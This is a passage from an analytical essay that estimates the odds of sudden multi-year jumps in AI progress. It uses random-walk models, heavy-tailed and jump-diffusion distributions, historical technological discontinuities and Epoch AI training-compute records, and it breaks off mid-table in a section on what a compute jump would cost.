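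The same reasoning applies to predicting AI benchmark scores from training compute. If compute keeps growing steadily, knowing its growth will hardly reduce the uncertainty. Knowing it would help if developers suddenly built far more or far fewer data centres, because the drift predicted by a model based on compute would change, while that of a time trend would not. For costs, Lafond and colleagues similarly recommend the time trend for business-as-usual forecasts, since it is simpler and about as accurate, and experience curves for judging policies, provided that experience causes the fall in costs. Their study does not establish that it does. Falling costs can also raise production, because cheaper products sell better.

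*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of such time-series models from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) in Oxford. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts technologies that spread along an S-curve rather than a steady exponential trend, with growth that is rapid at first and later levels off. Although its method was tested for accuracy, its 90 percent interval for the solar electricity generated in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a sixteenfold range. A random walk with constant drift never levels off, so it suits a cost or an open-ended index better than a benchmark with a top score of 100 percent. A new research programme at INET Oxford will collect data on how quickly AI spreads and how its capabilities improve, which could eventually reduce the need to rely on data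 from other technologies.

### Whether costs are a fair guide to AI

The main reason to use cost series is that researchers have tested them with thousands of hindcasts, which show how large the errors were and how they grew over time. AI's record is too short for a comparable test. Some cost series are also closely related to AI, because training compute grows partly because chips get better and cheaper.

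There is also some evidence that time-series methods work for AI benchmarks. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares several ways to predict language models' next scores from their earlier ones. With monthly data, every method that modelled how scores develop over time beat the assumption that the next score will equal the latest. One of these methods, simple exponential smoothing, includes no trend and predicts the next score from a weighted average of past scores, in which recent ones count most. Since this worked better than using the latest score alone, part of each month's deviation is probably temporary. In cost series, by contrast, shocks tend to continue into the following year. A forecaster who applied the cost model with θ = 0.63 to monthly AI scores would therefore expect surprises to grow, when many of them probably fade.

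A more basic objection is that the cost of a product and the best available performance may not progress in the same way. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors to track the level that only the top 1 percent of components reached on measures such as memory speed. It counted a rise of more than about 26 percent between observations as a substantial advance. In a detailed study of 29 measures, 78 percent of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year brought an average of 79 percent of the logarithmic gain.

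These percentages alone don't show that the shocks were unusual. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's wider set of 204 measures, substantial advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11 percent. If advances came independently at that rate, 89 percent of episodes would last only one year. Choosing periods that begin with a large gain also makes the first year look important. The bigger difference from the cost series is that almost nine in ten yearly observations had no substantial advance. If all progress came in equal steps in 11 percent of years, the volatility ratio would be about 2.8, nearly four times the value for fast cost series. Small gains in the other years would lower it.

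A ratio of 2.8 is probably much too high for a broad index of AI ability, because each component measure describes a single feature and averaging over many features smooths out the steps. If 14 independent measures improve equally fast and each has a ratio of 2.8, their average has a ratio of about 0.76. But the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index are far from independent, because one better model can raise many scores at once.

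The component data do support another feature of the random walk, that the timing of shocks is hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast advances from the earlier record of the best products. Adding 20 indicators of competition, product variety and market growth made the forecasts worse. The time since the last advance did not reliably predict the next one either, once they allowed for slow changes in how often advances occurred.

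Benchmark records can also be smoother than the progress behind them. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. It was a large advance, and removing it would greatly harm many image-recognition models. Yet the paper that introduced it only lowered the best error rate on a standard test from 4.94 to 4.82 percent. The suggested explanation is that researchers stopped improving their results once they had beaten the record. The rest of the gain would then appear in later papers, where it looks like steady progress. Companies that compete to sell the best model have more reason to use the whole gain at once, so past benchmark data might understate the jumps that are possible now.

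Problems with the cost data bias the ratio in both directions. Some of the noise is unrelated to technical progress, because several series record prices instead of costs, and sellers may change prices for strategic reasons. Unit costs also don't show how much better televisions became over the years. An AI index has no equivalent of a change in profit margins, so the borrowed ratio may be too high in this respect. Averaging over the year lowers the ratio. If costs follow a random walk, changes between yearly averages have only two-thirds of the variance of changes between single dates a year apart. An AI record is a score on a particular date, so a ratio of 0.76 from yearly averages corresponds to about 0.93.

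The choice of technologies probably makes the ratio too low as well. Lafond and colleagues warn that the database is not a representative sample, because it consists of experience curves that researchers had already published, and researchers are probably more likely to publish a curve when improvement is steady. Farmer and Lafond's test for significant improvement also removes the noisiest series. With 16 yearly changes, a technology fails the test if its ratio is above about three. US corn, which they excluded, has a ratio of more than eight. The exclusion matters less for AI, because its improvement is clearly not due to chance. But the ratio still varies widely among the technologies that passed. For the 51 in the study of experience curves, it ranges from 0.45 for geothermal electricity to 3.6 for primary aluminium, with a median of about one.

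For a broad AI index, a range of 0.5 to 1 is a more defensible starting point than 0.76 alone. The five fast technologies span almost exactly this range, and it makes a three-year jump within one year an event of three to six standard deviations. Judging by the electronic components, the ratio for a single benchmark or skill could be well above 1. A Gaussian would also describe such a series poorly, because the measure barely moves in most years and then leaps ahead.

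## How the assumed tail changes the odds

At a volatility ratio of 0.76, a three-year jump within one year is a shock of 3.9 standard deviations. The chance of such a shock in any one year can be 1 in 25,000 or 1 in 90, depending on the tail forecasters assume.

### One volatility ratio, three sets of odds

The table gives the chance of gaining at least a certain number of extra years of progress within one year when *c* = 0.76.

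| Assumed noise | 1 extra year | 2 extra years | 3 extra years | 5 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 9.4% | 0.4% | 0.004% | 2 in 100 billion |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, same variance | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| Gaussian, *K* estimated from five yearly changes | 15% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

In the Gaussian row, the drift and volatility are known. The Student t row has the same volatility but heavy-tailed shocks. In the last row, the shocks are Gaussian again, but the forecaster estimates the drift and volatility from only five yearly changes, so the forecast error follows a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom.

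Take a three-year jump with heavy-tailed shocks. A standard Student t variable with 3 degrees of freedom has a variance of 3, so the forecaster multiplies it by *K*/√3 to get shocks with volatility *K*. The jump is 3/0.76 = 3.95 times the volatility, which is 3.95 × √3 = 6.84 on the standard t scale. For this distribution the probability has an exact formula. With *w* = *c*/*J*,

*P* = [arctan(*w*) − *w*/(1 + *w*²)] / π

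Here *w* is 0.76/3 = 0.2533, and the two terms in the bracket are 0.24811 and 0.23806. Dividing their difference, 0.01005, by π gives a probability of 0.0032, or about 1 in 310. The chance that a Gaussian shock exceeds 3.95 standard deviations is 1 in 25,000, about 80 times lower.

The heavy-tailed Student t distribution gives lower odds of a one-year jump than a Gaussian with the same variance. A few very large shocks contribute much of the Student t's variance, so its ordinary shocks must be smaller. About 82 percent of years fall within one volatility of the trend, compared with 68 percent for the Gaussian. The two distributions give equal odds for a jump of about 1.6 extra years. For larger jumps, the Student t gives higher odds, and the Gaussian odds fall ever more steeply. A jump of five extra years is 1.7 million times less likely than a jump of three under the Gaussian, but only 4.4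 times less likely under the Student t, whose tail shrinks roughly with the cube of the jump's size. At five years, the Student t odds are 30 million times higher than the Gaussian odds.

A heavy tail also makes the estimated chance of a jump less sensitive to the volatility ratio *c*. As *c* goes from 0.5 to 1, the range for fast technologies, the Gaussian chance of a three-year jump rises from 1 in a billion to 1 in 740, while the Student t chance rises only from 1 in 1,050 to 1 in 140. A forecaster who assumes Gaussian noise therefore needs a very precise value of *c*, which nobody has for AI.

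The heavy tail in the last row of the table comes only from uncertainty about the volatility, and more data reduce that uncertainty. With sixteen yearly changes instead of five, the chance of a five-year jump falls from 0.2 percent to about 1 in 160,000. But if the shocks themselves have heavy tails, more data don't change the odds.

The 0.2 percent odds are probably too high for someone who estimates *c* from other technologies, since they limit how large *c* can plausibly be. If *c* is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.76 or 1 and the shocks are Gaussian, the chance of a five-year jump is about 1 in 10 million. Uncertainty about *c* therefore can't make a five-year jump on a broad index likely enough to matter unless *c* could be well above 1, but a heavy tail in the shocks can.

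### A power law for the largest deviations

The Student t distribution uses a single curve for small and large shocks, so the many ordinary years have a strong influence on the fit. Statisticians who study floods and financial crashes often ignore the ordinary observations and fit a curve only to those above a high threshold. As Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain, the excess over a sufficiently high threshold follows approximately the same family of curves, called the generalised Pareto distribution, for a wide range of original distributions. For a threshold of *u* extra years, the chance of a jump larger than *J* is

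*P*(jump > *J*) = *p* × [1 + ξ(*J* − *u*)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Here *p* is the chance of exceeding the threshold at all, σ is a scale in years, and ξ is the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law, and for large jumps the odds fall in proportion to *J*^(−α), where α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and each additional year divides the odds by the same factor. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible jump.

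When σ = ξ*u*, the formula simplifies to *p*(*u*/*J*)^α. If a jump of more than two years has a yearly chance of 1 percent, as in the Student t row above, the yearly chance of a five-year jump is 1 percent divided by 2.5^α.

| Exponent α | Shape ξ | Chance of a five-year jump in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.16% (1 in 625) |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.064% (1 in 1,560) |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.026% (1 in 3,900) |
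| 6 | 0.17 | 0.004% (1 in 24,000) |

So two forecasters who agree on the odds of a two-year jump can differ by a factor of almost 40 on the odds of a five-year jump. Replacing the power law of exponent 3 with an exponential tail of the same scale (two-thirds of a year) would lower the chance of a five-year jump from 0.064 to 0.011 percent. These differences are much smaller than the difference between a Gaussian and any of these tails.

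The estimate also depends on the threshold above which the tail is fitted. A Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a power-law tail with an exponent of 3, but it approaches that shape only gradually. Extrapolating from its 5.4 percent chance of a one-year jump, a simple power law gives a 0.043 percent chance of a five-year jump, but the exact figure is 0.073 percent. A low threshold lets ordinary observations distort the estimated tail, but raising it leaves less data to fit. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold and suggest that a fit needs at least about 20 observations above it. If two-year jumps have a 1 percent chance each year, collecting 20 of them takes about 2,000 series-years (a series-year is one year of data on one technology).

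Even then the shape remains very uncertain. For large samples, the standard error of the estimated ξ is (1 + ξ)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations above the threshold. With an estimate of 0.33 and 20 observations, the standard error is 0.30 and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.25 to 0.92. If σ stays at two-thirds of a year, a five-year jump has a 0.17 percent chance at the upper end of that interval and is impossible at the lower end, where the tail stops at about 4.7 years. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since these estimates can be heavily biased in small samples.

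A negative estimate of ξ would not prove large jumps impossible. Gaussian data have no upper limit, and in theory their excesses approach an exponential shape, with ξ = 0, but they do so extremely slowly that in practice the fitted ξ is negative. No measure of technological progress has a record comparable to the one Belzile and Davison use to illustrate their methods, which contains 3,311 daily rainfall totals from Padua, all from a single season of the year.

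### Ordinary noise plus rare leaps

A power law treats a great breakthrough as a larger version of an ordinary good year. Breakthroughs may instead come from a separate process, which does nothing in most years. Merton (1976), in *Option pricing when underlying stock returns are discontinuous*, proposed such a model for share prices because they showed far too many outliers for a Gaussian with constant variance. In his model, known as jump-diffusion, prices fluctuate continuously as marginal news comes in. Now and then, important news about the company moves the price by a large amount at once. (Merton calls these moves jumps. Here they are leaps, since a jump of *J* years also includes the ordinary noise.)

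Leaps arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, so the number in any year follows a Poisson distribution. When their sizes are Gaussian, the year's total change is a weighted sum of Gaussians, one for each possible number of leaps, which *Linear and Nonlinear Partial Integro-Differential Equations arising from Finance* (2022) writes out in full. For technological progress, let *m* be the average size of a leap in years of progress and δ the standard deviation of the sizes. If progress in years without leaps follows the trend with a volatility ratio of *c*, the chance of a jump is

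*P*(jump > *J*) = Σ (e^(−λ) λʲ / *j*!) × *Q*[(*J* − *jm*) / √(*c*² + *j*δ²)]

where *j* is the number of leaps in the year and *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds *z*. If leaps are rare, only two terms matter. *Entropic Dynamics of Jump-Diffusion Option Pricing* (2026) derives the same density by another route and puts the short-term case simply: either there is ordinary noise alone, or there is ordinary noise with one leap on top. At a rate of 1 percent a year, two leaps come in the same year only once in about 20,000 years.

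Suppose leaps come at that rate and average three years of progress, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. With *c* = 0.76, the yearly chances of gaining one, two, three and five extra years are 10, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.12 percent. Ordinary noise produces nearly all the one-year jumps, and leaps produce nearly all those of three years or more. If leaps instead average two years, with a standard deviation of one, the chance of a two-year jump hardly changes, at 0.9 percent, but the chance of a five-year jump drops to 0.01 percent.

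Raising the volatility cannot make up for leaving the leaps out. In the example with larger leaps, they increase the overall volatility ratio only from 0.76 to 0.83. A Gaussian with a ratio of 0.83 gives a five-year jump a chance of about 1 in a billion, but the true chance is 0.12 percent. Merton found the same problem for investors who sell options and protect themselves with a method that ignores leaps. They appear to earn more than they should in quiet periods, and then a leap causes a large loss. No finite variance in the formula would have protected them. Similarly, if a technology leaps at a rate of 1 percent a year, there is an 88 percent chance of seeing no leap in 13 years, and a forecaster who sees only those years may wrongly conclude that it never leaps.

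The share of progress that comes in large pieces also matters in models where AI speeds up its own development. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes one in which each new idea makes later ideas come faster, until growth runs away. In the paper's example, this happens after 16.65 months if the ideas are very small. If progress starts at the same average rate but comes in a few large ideas, the timing varies widely, and the chance of runaway growth within a year is 14 to 20 percent. Those percentages depend on how the model matches large and small ideas to the same starting speed, and the paper presents them as illustrations, not forecasts.

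The leap model suits a single AI skill better than a broad index that averages many skills, because a single skill may barely move for years, like M'Hamdi and Jeong's electronic components. In both cases the forecaster still needs to know how often leaps occur and how large they typically are, and a short record without any leaps provides neither.

### What data could settle the choice

Farmer and Lafond tested for heavy tails by simulating random walks with drift, drawing the shocks from Student t distributions with 3 or 7 degrees of freedom, and measuring how the mean squared forecast error grew with the horizon. The heavy tails raised errors mainly at short horizons, so they could not explain the large errors at long horizons in the real data, but autocorrelation could. Farmer and Lafond concluded that heavy tails were not the main thing missing from the model.

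That was a reasonable answer to the question of how errors grow over as much as 20 years, but it is little help in estimating the odds of a jump within one year. If the forecaster knows *K*, the expected squared error depends only on the variance of the shocks, so Gaussian and Student t shocks with the same *K* give the same result. A heavy tail affects this test only because forecasters have to estimate *K* and can greatly underestimate it. This effect fades over long horizons, because error in the estimated drift becomes the largest part of the forecast error. A large shock among the five past changes distorts the estimated drift, but it also raises the estimate of *K*, by which the researchers divide the error.

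Their other test compared the whole distribution of errors with the predicted Student t. This too was unlikely to reveal a heavy tail in the shocks, because estimating *K* from five changes had already given the predicted distribution a heavy tail. The researchers also measured the fit by the gaps between the two cumulative distributions, which are tiny in the far tail because an event with a 0.07 percent chance changes the cumulative distribution by less than a thousandth. The one-year errors, which were larger than the model predicted, would be the best place to look for heavy tails.

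Even with larger datasets, the type of tail would be hard to identify. According to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), researchers can rarely be certain that a quantity follows a power law, and the law often holds only above some minimum value. Heyde and Kou, in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, explain why popular methods have surprising difficulty telling exponential-type tails from power-law ones. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) tested eight statistics on 10,000 simulated samples for each case. For samples of 100 observations from a power-law tail with ξ = 0.35 (an exponent close to 3), the statistics correctly rejected an exponential tail in 71 to 84 percent of samples. With ξ = 0.1 and 200 observations, they did so in only 22 to 33 percent.

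All the observations in those samples came from the tail. If jumps of at least one year happen in 5 percent of years, collecting 100 of them takes 2,000 series-years. If jumps of at least two years happen in 1 percent of years, it takes 10,000. Heavy tails also make averages less reliable. According to *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), an average of 120 observations from a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is about as dependable as an average of 30 Gaussian observations. If the noise in AI progress has a heavy tail, the short record of that progress is therefore an even less reliable guide to the drift than it seems.

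A simpler approach is to ignore the curve and count the jumps. By the rule of three, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. For example, at a rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 trials without an event is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. A researcher therefore needs about 300 independent series-years without a jump to rule out a 1 percent yearly chance of one. Ruling out the Student t figure takes about 940 series-years for a three-year jump and about 4,100 for a five-year jump.

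The series that Farmer and Lafond used contain about 950 yearly changes, which would be just enough to test the figure for three years if they were independent, but they are far from independent. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, including both polystyrene and the styrene it is made from, and much of the chemical data comes from a single book published in 1972. If every ten series shared their shocks, the data would be equivalent to only 95 independent yearly changes and could not rule out rates below about 3 percent. The five fast technologies that most resemble AI have 116 yearly changes between them, which could not rule out a rate of 2.6 percent even if they included no jumps. For AI itself, neither of the two full yearly changes in the current trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index contained a three-year jump, which rules out only yearly rates above 78 percent.

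A single large jump would be much more informative than many years without one. Under Gaussian noise with *c* = 0.76, the chance of at least one five-year jump in 950 series-years is about 1 in 44 million. If researchers found one, they would have to reject either the Gaussian assumption or the volatility ratio, unless the jump was a measurement error or the start of a faster trend.

### Counting jumps directly

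AI Impacts' collection of historical discontinuities contains many such events, though mostly in technologies that progressed slowly. It averages one large, robust discontinuity (at least a hundred years of progress) per thousand years, far more than the models predict. Even under the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and *c* = 0.76, a hundred-year jump has a yearly chance of only about 1 in 11 million.

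Part of the difference comes from how AI Impacts chose its trends, and part from measuring jumps in years of progress. If a technology improves by half a percent a year, a hundred years of progress is an improvement of 65 percent, which one good invention can achieve. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so a hundred years of progress would multiply it by about 10⁷⁰. Historical counts of hundred-year jumps are therefore weak evidence about AI, even if a few years' worth of progress is a useful unit for both AI and slower technologies.

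The collection suggests that technologies differ in how prone they are to jumps. Of the 20 trends with at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, 14 had several. Large, robust discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of progress in the average trend, but 38 percent in the trends that had any. A single rate for all technologies would be too high for most and too low for the rest.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list compiled without discontinuities in mind. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology, read up on each and judged whether it had ever advanced suddenly. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the advances "big", among them powered flight and wartime radar. Assuming a third of these would pass AI Impacts'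 stricter test, he estimated that 4 of the 50 technologies, or roughly 10 percent, had a large and robust discontinuity.

To turn this into a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology had existed before its first big discontinuity. Counting from the first mention of the technology, the average wait was 1,055 years, or about 0.1 percent a year. But apart from printing in about 1450, all of the discontinuities came after 1750. When he left out printing and started counting in 1750, or when the technology began if that was later, the average fell to 88 years, or about 1 percent a year. Since 10 percent of technologies have such a discontinuity, the rate for a technology we know nothing else about is 0.1 percent a year.

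For AI, Sempere raised the chance of ever having a large and robust discontinuity to 30 percent, and the yearly rate if AI does have them to 2 percent. Multiplying the two gives 0.6 percent a year. He based this adjustment on his forecasting experience rather than a calculation, and noted that the estimates might apply only while humans do the research. He also suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them.

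Sempere's discontinuities have no measured sizes, so they can only be compared indirectly with a three-year jump. Every jump of a hundred years is also a jump of at least three years, so a jump of at least three years must be at least as likely as one of a hundred. If Sempere's 0.1 percent for an arbitrary technology is right, the Gaussian figure of 0.004 percent for three years is at least 25 times too low for such a technology. The Student t figure of 0.3 percent is compatible with Sempere's estimate.

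Readers questioned whether the 50 entries were comparable. Robotics, for example, covers many more technologies than condoms do, and a broad field has more chances to contain a discontinuity. Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow entries and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each. He found medium-sized ones in 29 percent of the broad entries and 10 percent of the narrow ones, so the concern has some support for smaller advances. AI Impacts had also studied eight of the entries and found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. That rate is close to Sempere's assumption of one in three, but eight cases are too few to test it well.

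Sempere suggested that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity, because it had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) only a few months after the largest earlier model had reached 17 billion. A commenter replied that OpenAI had simply spent more to follow a known scaling law, which predicts how performance improves as developers use more resources. On this view, a sudden advance that follows a sudden increase in spending is not a technological discontinuity, and it is easier to foresee. The commenter estimated that a secret five-year national project would have cost about $1 trillion, compared with $100 million for the projects of the time, and that this ten-thousandfold difference equalled slightly less than four years of growth in training compute.

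Someone preparing for AI has little reason to care whether a jump came from a new idea or a larger budget. Another commenter pointed out that spending also caused several of AI Impacts' discontinuities. Leaving those cases out would make the historical rate too low. The cause does matter for the forecast, because people can watch spending. If they know that no developer is about to increase its budget sharply, they should lower the odds of a jump from spending. A jump of almost four years is small by AI Impacts' standards, but it is larger than most of the jumps in the table of odds.

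The same discussion also covered which measure to use. One commenter argued that even if GPT-3 was on trend in predicting text, it could still have been a discontinuity in reasoning, common sense or writing code, and that any strategically important ability should count. Being free to choose the measure makes jumps easier to find after the fact. Another commenter warned, conversely, that anyone who searches enough archives can find some measure on which a revolution looks gradual. Sempere's example of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, shows how both can happen. He counted it as a discontinuity because it was much better for miniaturisation, although it was worse than existing transistors in its first years.

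Even with a fixed measure, the assumed shape of the trend can determine whether an event is in the tail, as it did for the Great Eastern. In the earlier study *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere examined the record time for travelling around the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of a linear trend in travel time, but 27.5 years ahead of a trend in its logarithm.

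None of these counts can determine the exponent of the tail, but they make it hard to be confident in a Gaussian. A forecaster who can't decide between the models can average them. With a weight of 90 percent on the Gaussian row of the table and 10 percent on the Student t, the yearly chance is 0.04 percent for a three-year jump and 0.007 percent for a five-year one. Equal weights give 0.16 and 0.04 percent. Almost all of these probabilities come from the Student t, so its weight matters far more than the details of the Gaussian. Equal weights seem more reasonable, because the cost data are hardly a test of the far tail and both historical collections contain advances that a Gaussian would practically rule out.

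## Noise in frontier training compute

The record of training compute is long enough to estimate its volatility ratio directly, so forecasters do not need to use one from transistors or solar panels. Developers have to buy or rent the chips for every extra operation, so money and chip supply limit how large a jump can be, which is not true of the cost series.

### How Epoch AI builds the series

Few developers publish the compute used to train their models. When they don't, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design, according to its *Estimation*. For most language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed in training. If the design is secret but the hardware is known, Epoch multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share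 of peak speed that chips reach in practice, typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. For example, OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days for an image model called ImageGPT. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch may infer compute from benchmark scores, using models whose compute it knows.

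In 2024, Epoch AI counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. By October 2026, Epoch AI counted only the top five.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. This interval measures uncertainty about the drift, not the noise, but it greatly affects how much compute a jump represents. Three extra years of growth multiply compute by 64 at the bottom of the interval and by 216 at the top. The calculations below use 4.5 times a year, which is close to the average since 2010. At that rate, three extra years give 91 times the expected compute, and five give about 1,800 times.

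### The noise in years of progress

Epoch AI publishes no residual spread for this trend, but anyone can calculate one from its public table of models. The simplest way is to take the largest run known at the end of each year and measure the gain over the previous year in powers of ten. From 2010 to 2025, the record rose from 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations to 5 × 10²⁶, set by xAI's Grok 4. The fifteen yearly gains were 0, 1.05, 0.64, 2.06, 0.10, 1.24, 0, 0.12, 1.10, 0.45, 0.81, 0.13, 1.27, 0 and 1.00.

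Yearly increases in frontier training compute average 0.66 powers of ten, or a factor of 4.6, with a standard deviation of 0.62. The volatility ratio is therefore 0.93, near the top of the range of 0.5 to 1 for fast-improving technologies. At that ratio, a typical yearly shock equals about 11 months of progress. Residuals from a fitted trend line are slightly smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.51 powers of ten, or about nine months of progress.

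The largest yearly gain, in 2014, amounts to a jump of 2.1 years. None of the fifteen years contained a three-year jump, but this only rules out a yearly chance of such a jump above 18 percent.

Years with large gains in training compute also tend to be followed by years with small ones. Successive gains have a correlation of −0.52, whereas Farmer and Lafond's cost data imply about +0.45. If every deviation from the trend line were temporary, the correlation would be −0.5, so the compute record looks more trend-stationary than like a random walk. This is suggestive at best, because there are only fifteen gains and the standard error is about 0.26. A plausible explanation is that a developer that has just paid for a record-breaking run on a new cluster has little reason to pay for another until the next cluster is ready. An unusually large run would then bring forward compute that was coming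 anyway, and shocks would add up less over several years than they would in a random walk.

### AlphaGo Zero and other outliers

An early estimate of the trend shows how much one run can affect the result. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. The series covered selected well-known results and ended with DeepMind's self-taught Go program, AlphaGo Zero, and its close relative AlphaZero. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) called the rate "astoundingly fast". Had that rate continued, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 65,000 times as much compute as Grok 4.

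Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of about 300. A commenter on *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* put it at about 2 × 10²³ operations in 2021, but Epoch AI's table now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰. The difference may depend on whether one counts the simulated games that generated the program's training data, which used most of its compute. AlphaGo Zero was 2.9 years ahead of the trend line fitted above according to the older estimate, but 0.9 years behind it according to the newer one.

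Farmer and Lafond's drift estimate depends only on the first and last points, so an outlier at the end of a series distorts it most. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compute grew 13-fold a year using the old figure for AlphaGo Zero and 4.2-fold using the new one. The lower rate is close to the modern trend.

Sevilla and colleagues reduced this problem in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) by using 98 notable models, so that a single run had little weight. Epoch AI gives their result as 4.4-fold growth in training compute a year between 2010 and 2022. They also separately analysed models whose compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window, on a logarithmic scale. A run the size of the old AlphaGo Zero estimate easily meets that threshold. Compute for these large models grew only 2.3-fold a year from 2016 to 2022. Outliers can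 flatten a trend when they fall at its start, as well as steepen it when they fall at its end.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis fitted the frontier trend with and without AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, but preferred to exclude them because it considered them untypical of modern machine learning. It also measured how well trends fitted to most of the models predicted the rest. The prediction errors appear to be in powers of ten, so dividing them by yearly growth in the same units converts them into years.

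| Models and trend | Growth per year | Typical error, powers of ten | Typical error, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 4.1× | 1.81 | 2.9 |
| Top ten at release | 5.3× | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Top ten without the two AlphaGo runs | 5.3× | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Top ten, slower growth after 2018 | 3.3× | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| The same, without the two AlphaGo runs | 4.2× | 0.71 | 1.2 |

The last two rows use the growth rate after 2018. The two AlphaGo runs barely change the single trend but make a large difference to the later one. They also change the event a forecaster is trying to predict, since three extra years of growth mean 37 times more compute at the lower recent rate and 73 times more at the higher one. None of these errors should be used as the volatility of the frontier, because they include the gap between the largest and tenth-largest models at the same date, which the year-end record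 excludes.

But the record also contains outliers. The 2014 jump was partly due to SNM-skip, an obscure language model trained with an estimated 3 × 10²⁰ operations, more than five times the previous record.

| Year-end record | *c* | Three-year jump in one year, Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current table, 2010–2025 | 0.93 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 175 |
| Without SNM-skip | 0.76 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 310 |
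| With the old figure for AlphaGo Zero | 1.00 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 140 |
| Gains since the end of 2019 only | 0.82 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 250 |

Removing one largely forgotten model from the data makes a three-year jump 16 times less likely if the noise is Gaussian, but changes the odds by less than a factor of two if the noise follows a Student t distribution.

### Estimation error and missing models

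Some of this noise comes from errors in the compute estimates, not from the training runs themselves. Epoch AI labels each estimate by its accuracy. "Confident" values should be within a factor of 3 of the truth in 90 percent of cases, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. The figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. If errors are Gaussian on a log scale, a speculative estimate has a standard error of 0.91 powers of ten, which is equivalent to 1.4 years of progress and larger than the whole volatility of the record.

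Each yearly gain is calculated from two estimates, so it contains the errors in both, except in years without a new record. If every record-setting estimate were "confident" and the errors were independent, they would explain almost 40 percent of the variance in the yearly gains, and the volatility ratio for real compute would fall from 0.93 to about 0.7. If all the estimates were only "likely", the errors alone would produce more variance than the data contain. So the errors must usually be smaller than that, or neighbouring estimates must have errors in common. Errors in the estimated compute levels also make a small gain likely to follow a big one, which could explain part of the negative correlation.

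Missing models are a bigger problem for the current frontier, because training compute is in effect undisclosed for almost all frontier models since mid-2025. Epoch AI's table, which runs to September 2025, has estimates for Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but none for GPT-5 or any Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited from early 2025 onwards. In September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, 14 months after its release.

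If training compute kept growing 4.5 times a year, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026, eight times as much as Grok 4. Treating the missing data as a year without growth raises the volatility ratio from 0.93 to 1.0. If a developer then revealed at the end of 2027 that it had been on trend all along, the published series would show a jump of 1.4 years. Inferring the missing values from benchmark scores would overestimate the compute of a model that did well because of a better training method, so a jump in efficiency would look like a jump in compute.

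### What a jump would cost

A forecaster can fit a heavy-tailed distribution to these data, but someone would have to pay for the jumps in compute it predicts. Part of the usual growth comes from better chips and longer training runs, and neither can speed up much at short notice. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. A sudden jump would therefore have to come mostly from using more chips.

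Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and estimates that the company's capacity grew that year from the equivalent of 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. That works out to a price of roughly $16,000 per H100 per year. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and the figures below assume 40 percent utilisation.

| Growth over Grok 4 within a year | Operations | Approximate cost |
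|---|---|---|
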